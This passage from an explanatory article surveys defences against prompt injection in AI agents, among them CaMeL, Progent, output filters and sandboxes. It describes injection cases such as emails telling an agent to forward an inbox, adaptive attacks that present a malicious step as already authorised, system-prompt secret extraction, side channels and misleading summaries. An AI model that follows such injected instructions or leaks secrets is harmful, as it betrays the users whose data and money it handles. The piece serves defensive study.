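4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address and its tags against a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, it sends the reminder. If not, it can ask the user to approve the message.

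The tags record what the system may do with each value, so they are roughly the capabilities that Hardy's solution to the confused deputy requires. CaMeL could also keep the user's emails from the company that supplies the privileged model, because the quarantined model's task is easier and a small model on the user's own computer could do it.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and stopped every injection of the kind it was designed to stop. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The seven-point loss is small, but AgentDojo suits CaMeL because few of its tasks require a change of plan. CaMeL completed none of the less predictable tasks in AgentDyn.

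Willison called CaMeL the first credible mitigation that doesn't "just throw more AI at the problem". The DeepMind researchers who developed it don't claim to have solved prompt injection, and they point out that users have to write and maintain security policies.

### Progent and rules that can only shrink

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls against a list of rules instead of tracking where data came from. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "allow a Slack message if the recipient is Alice". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. As in Conseca, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request, but in Progent it can also propose new rules as the agent learns more.

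That creates an opening for attackers, because the model proposes new rules after reading tool output that an attacker may have written. Progent therefore compares the new rules with the old ones before applying them. It uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to look for a tool call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would block. If there is none, then

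calls allowed by the new rules ⊆ calls allowed by the old rules

and Progent applies the update automatically. If there is such a call, the update is an expansion and needs approval.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model that writes the rules proposes allowing the agent to read email and post to Slack. The user approves this expansion. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name, and Progent applies this limit at once. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. If the injection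 had also fooled the model that writes the rules, the proposed rule would have been another expansion, which the user could have refused.

Shi and colleagues tested several settings on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First rules only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| All updates accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

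The agent completed about as many user tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

The 1.0 per cent figure comes from a test in which every expansion was approved. Progent's guarantee that an agent's permissions can't grow without approval therefore gave no protection. The rate was low because attacks rarely caused the model to write a harmful rule. Accepting every update was still safer than allowing none, since only 6 per cent of updates were expansions and the rest kept or tightened the rules. The perfect score in the last row assumes a careful reviewer who would never approve a payment rule without a limit on the recipient. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations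 of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax the rules, which remains possible whenever the reviewer is careless or absent.

### A small adaptive test

Defences inside the model also did well against fixed attacks before adaptive ones broke them. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, and these raised the attack success rate only slightly. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues, who build security tools for agents, independently tested Progent with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both controlled the agent and wrote Progent's rules.

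Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action to the rule-writing model as a necessary step that someone had already authorised. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three groups from AgentDojo and ran the whole test three times. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
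| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which reflects a weakness in the attack more than the strength of Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording the injection as a routine step made it less forceful, so the agent was less likely to obey. The office tasks don't show whether Progent works, because even without a defence the agent ignored the injections and continued with its work, which was mostly answering questions about calendars and emails.

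Progent also reduced performance much more here than in the original tests. Under the standard attack, the share of user tasks completed fell from 45.2 per cent without a defence to 27.1 per cent with Progent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model. A weak model probably writes poor rules, so a company with a better model should see a smaller drop in completed tasks.

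Nobody in the June test attacked Progent as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked those earlier defences, so its low figures don't show that it would survive such an effort. Rules on tool calls should still be harder to beat than a detector, because an attacker who fools the model must then find a harmful action that the rules already allow, or get someone to approve a new rule. Narisetty and colleagues propose an attack that uses only permitted actions as the next experiment.

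### Checking for known secrets

Ordinary code can also check what a model writes. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets into a model's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. A second model then tried to extract them by direct injection, making ten attempts per round and keeping the five best to revise for the next. Both models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off.

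The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's hidden name and 0.05 for each run of at least seven words copied from the system prompt. They compared nine configurations. With no defence, the attacker extracted everything within ten rounds. The table shows how long seven of the others lasted before the attacker scored at least 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets.

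| Defence | Rounds before a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Pattern filter and detector for incoming text | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's message | 84 |
| A ranking of instructions, stated in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| All defences together | Not reached in 500 |

The output filter is a piece of ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran the last two configurations three times each and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so 15,000 is probably the number for each configuration.)

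Looking for a known secret is much easier than looking for an injection, because the developer can give the filter an exact copy. If the secret is a random code of 16 letters and digits, it has 36^16 possible values, or about 8 × 10^24, so a harmless reply will practically never cause a false alarm by containing it.

The result is less impressive than the number of attacks suggests, because the filter and the scoring looked for nearly the same thing. If the model had spelled a secret backwards or encoded it, the filter would have let the reply through and the scoring would have missed the leak. The attacker kept only the attempts that scored well, so its search would not have favored such leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses reworded and encoded leaks. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

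The ninth configuration combined all the defences except the output filter. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks and never scored above 0.10, which is too low for a reply containing even one complete secret. Each of these defences failed within 300 rounds on its own, but together they protected the secrets for 500 rounds. This was only one run, though it suggests that layering imperfect defences is worthwhile.

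Deep and colleagues also advise developers not to put secrets in prompts. A separate program can hold a password and log in on the model's behalf, so that no injection can make the model reveal it. An injection might still make the model use that program to do something harmful. An output filter would also have been little use against EchoLeak, in which the confidential material was whatever the employee's files contained. The filter would have needed a copy of all those files, and it might still have missed a short summary that shared no sentences with the original.

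### Agents that can do less

A developer can avoid some of these problems by building a less general agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) collects designs that deliberately constrain agents to "prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). For example, a shop's chatbot might only be able to choose between showing an order's status, starting a return and calling a member of staff. An injection could make it choose the wrong one, but couldn't make it email out the customer list. The shop loses the flexibility that makes agents attractive, which may not matter if customers only ask for those three things.

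The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies go further and suggest that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. The billing program that only extracts an amount from each invoice is one such solution.

Sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do without limiting the kinds of tasks it can attempt. A coding agent might work on a disposable copy of a project, with no access to the network or to the programmer's other files. If an injection makes it delete everything, the programmer throws the copy away and starts again. But the agent can't download a missing software library, and every exception the programmer makes gives an attacker a possible way out. The finished code also has to leave the sandbox. If an injection has added a hidden weakness to it, the sandbox won't stop the programmer from using that code.

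An email assistant is harder to confine because its job is to read from and write to the outside world, but developers can still separate its parts. IsolateGPT, as described by Shi and colleagues, runs each application separately and asks the user before one communicates with another. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company's customer-support agent shares an environment with its billing and refund agents, so an attacker who compromises a scheduling tool used by the support agent can reach the other two.

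### Asking a person

CaMeL, Progent and IsolateGPT leave the decision to the user when their rules don't settle a case. Lena could pay her plumber this way if the monitor requested her approval instead of blocking the payment. CyberScoop reports that government guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also calls for a person to approve high-impact actions, and says the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

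Approval works badly if people have to give it too often. Suppose Lena gets 20 requests each working day, or about 5,000 a year, and one of the year's requests is a theft. If she approves everything without reading it, she is right 4,999 times and loses money once, so her daily experience gives her no reason to be more careful. Willison points out that even cautious people make such mistakes, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

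A system can ask less often by handling safe cases itself, as Progent does when an update only tightens the rules. When it does ask, it has to give the person a way to check the request. Lena can check a request to pay £180 to a certain account only if she can compare the account number with a record that didn't come from the email. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, similarly requires technical measures to support human oversight where an organisation relies on that oversight to control a risk. It also recommends that developers make outputs easy for people to assess.

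### What official guidance asks for

ETSI published these requirements in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and made them a European standard that December. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of each. The standard names indirect prompt injection as a risk that sets AI apart from traditional software, but its requirements are general duties, such as testing, logging and planning for incidents. It also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after organisations have applied the controls.

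To estimate that risk, David C suggests that developers imagine giving an attacker direct access to every tool the model can use, and ask what the worst outcome would be. The worst outcome may be acceptable if the agent can only search a public catalogue. Without a monitor, an attacker could use Lena's agent to empty a bank account. David C also sees some value in marking outside text with tags, but only to make attacks harder.

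Joint guidance announced on 1 May by CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, also warns that some systems check an agent's permissions only once, when it starts. If the situation then changes, an attacker can exploit a permission that should have lapsed. Lena's monitor avoids this by checking the label at every payment, because a context that was trusted when the agent started may have become untrusted since.

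### Where the controls stop

All label-based controls depend on someone assigning the right labels. Lena's own requests count as trusted, but she might paste in a paragraph from a web page without noticing an instruction in it. An email from a colleague also counts as trusted, but it could come from someone who stole the colleague's password. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES in its deployed form treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. That default keeps the agent working, but it means a forgotten label can create a vulnerability. They also found that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specifies how to assign labels in practice.

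Information can also escape through side channels, without appearing in any message. Suppose an agent opens a certain public web page only if a confidential report predicts a loss. Whoever runs the page learns about the loss from the visit. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels that work against their own system, one of which uses an error that the attacker deliberately triggers. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks in FIDES. To prevent them all, a monitor would have to forbid almost any action that outsiders can observe once the agent has read something confidential, and few agents would then be useful.

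Someone also has to write the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, still finds the permission system of Amazon's cloud service confusing, and he is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about permissions. A language model can write the policies instead, but then a person has to check them or accept that some will be wrong. Good default policies would help with common tools such as email and calendars, but they would help less in cases like Lena's, where an outside message is supposed to cause a payment. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for controls on actions.

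Finally, these controls do little about harm that an attacker causes through text alone. An email can make a quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary, and CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks from their aims. Shi and colleagues removed two attacks that use false information to steer the agent to a different hotel from their tests, because booking a hotel was part of the user's task and no limit on tools would have helped. Lena's monitor can stop her agent from paying the thief after it reads the thief's email, but the agent can still report in its summary that the plumber has a new account number, and Lena may then pay the thief herself.
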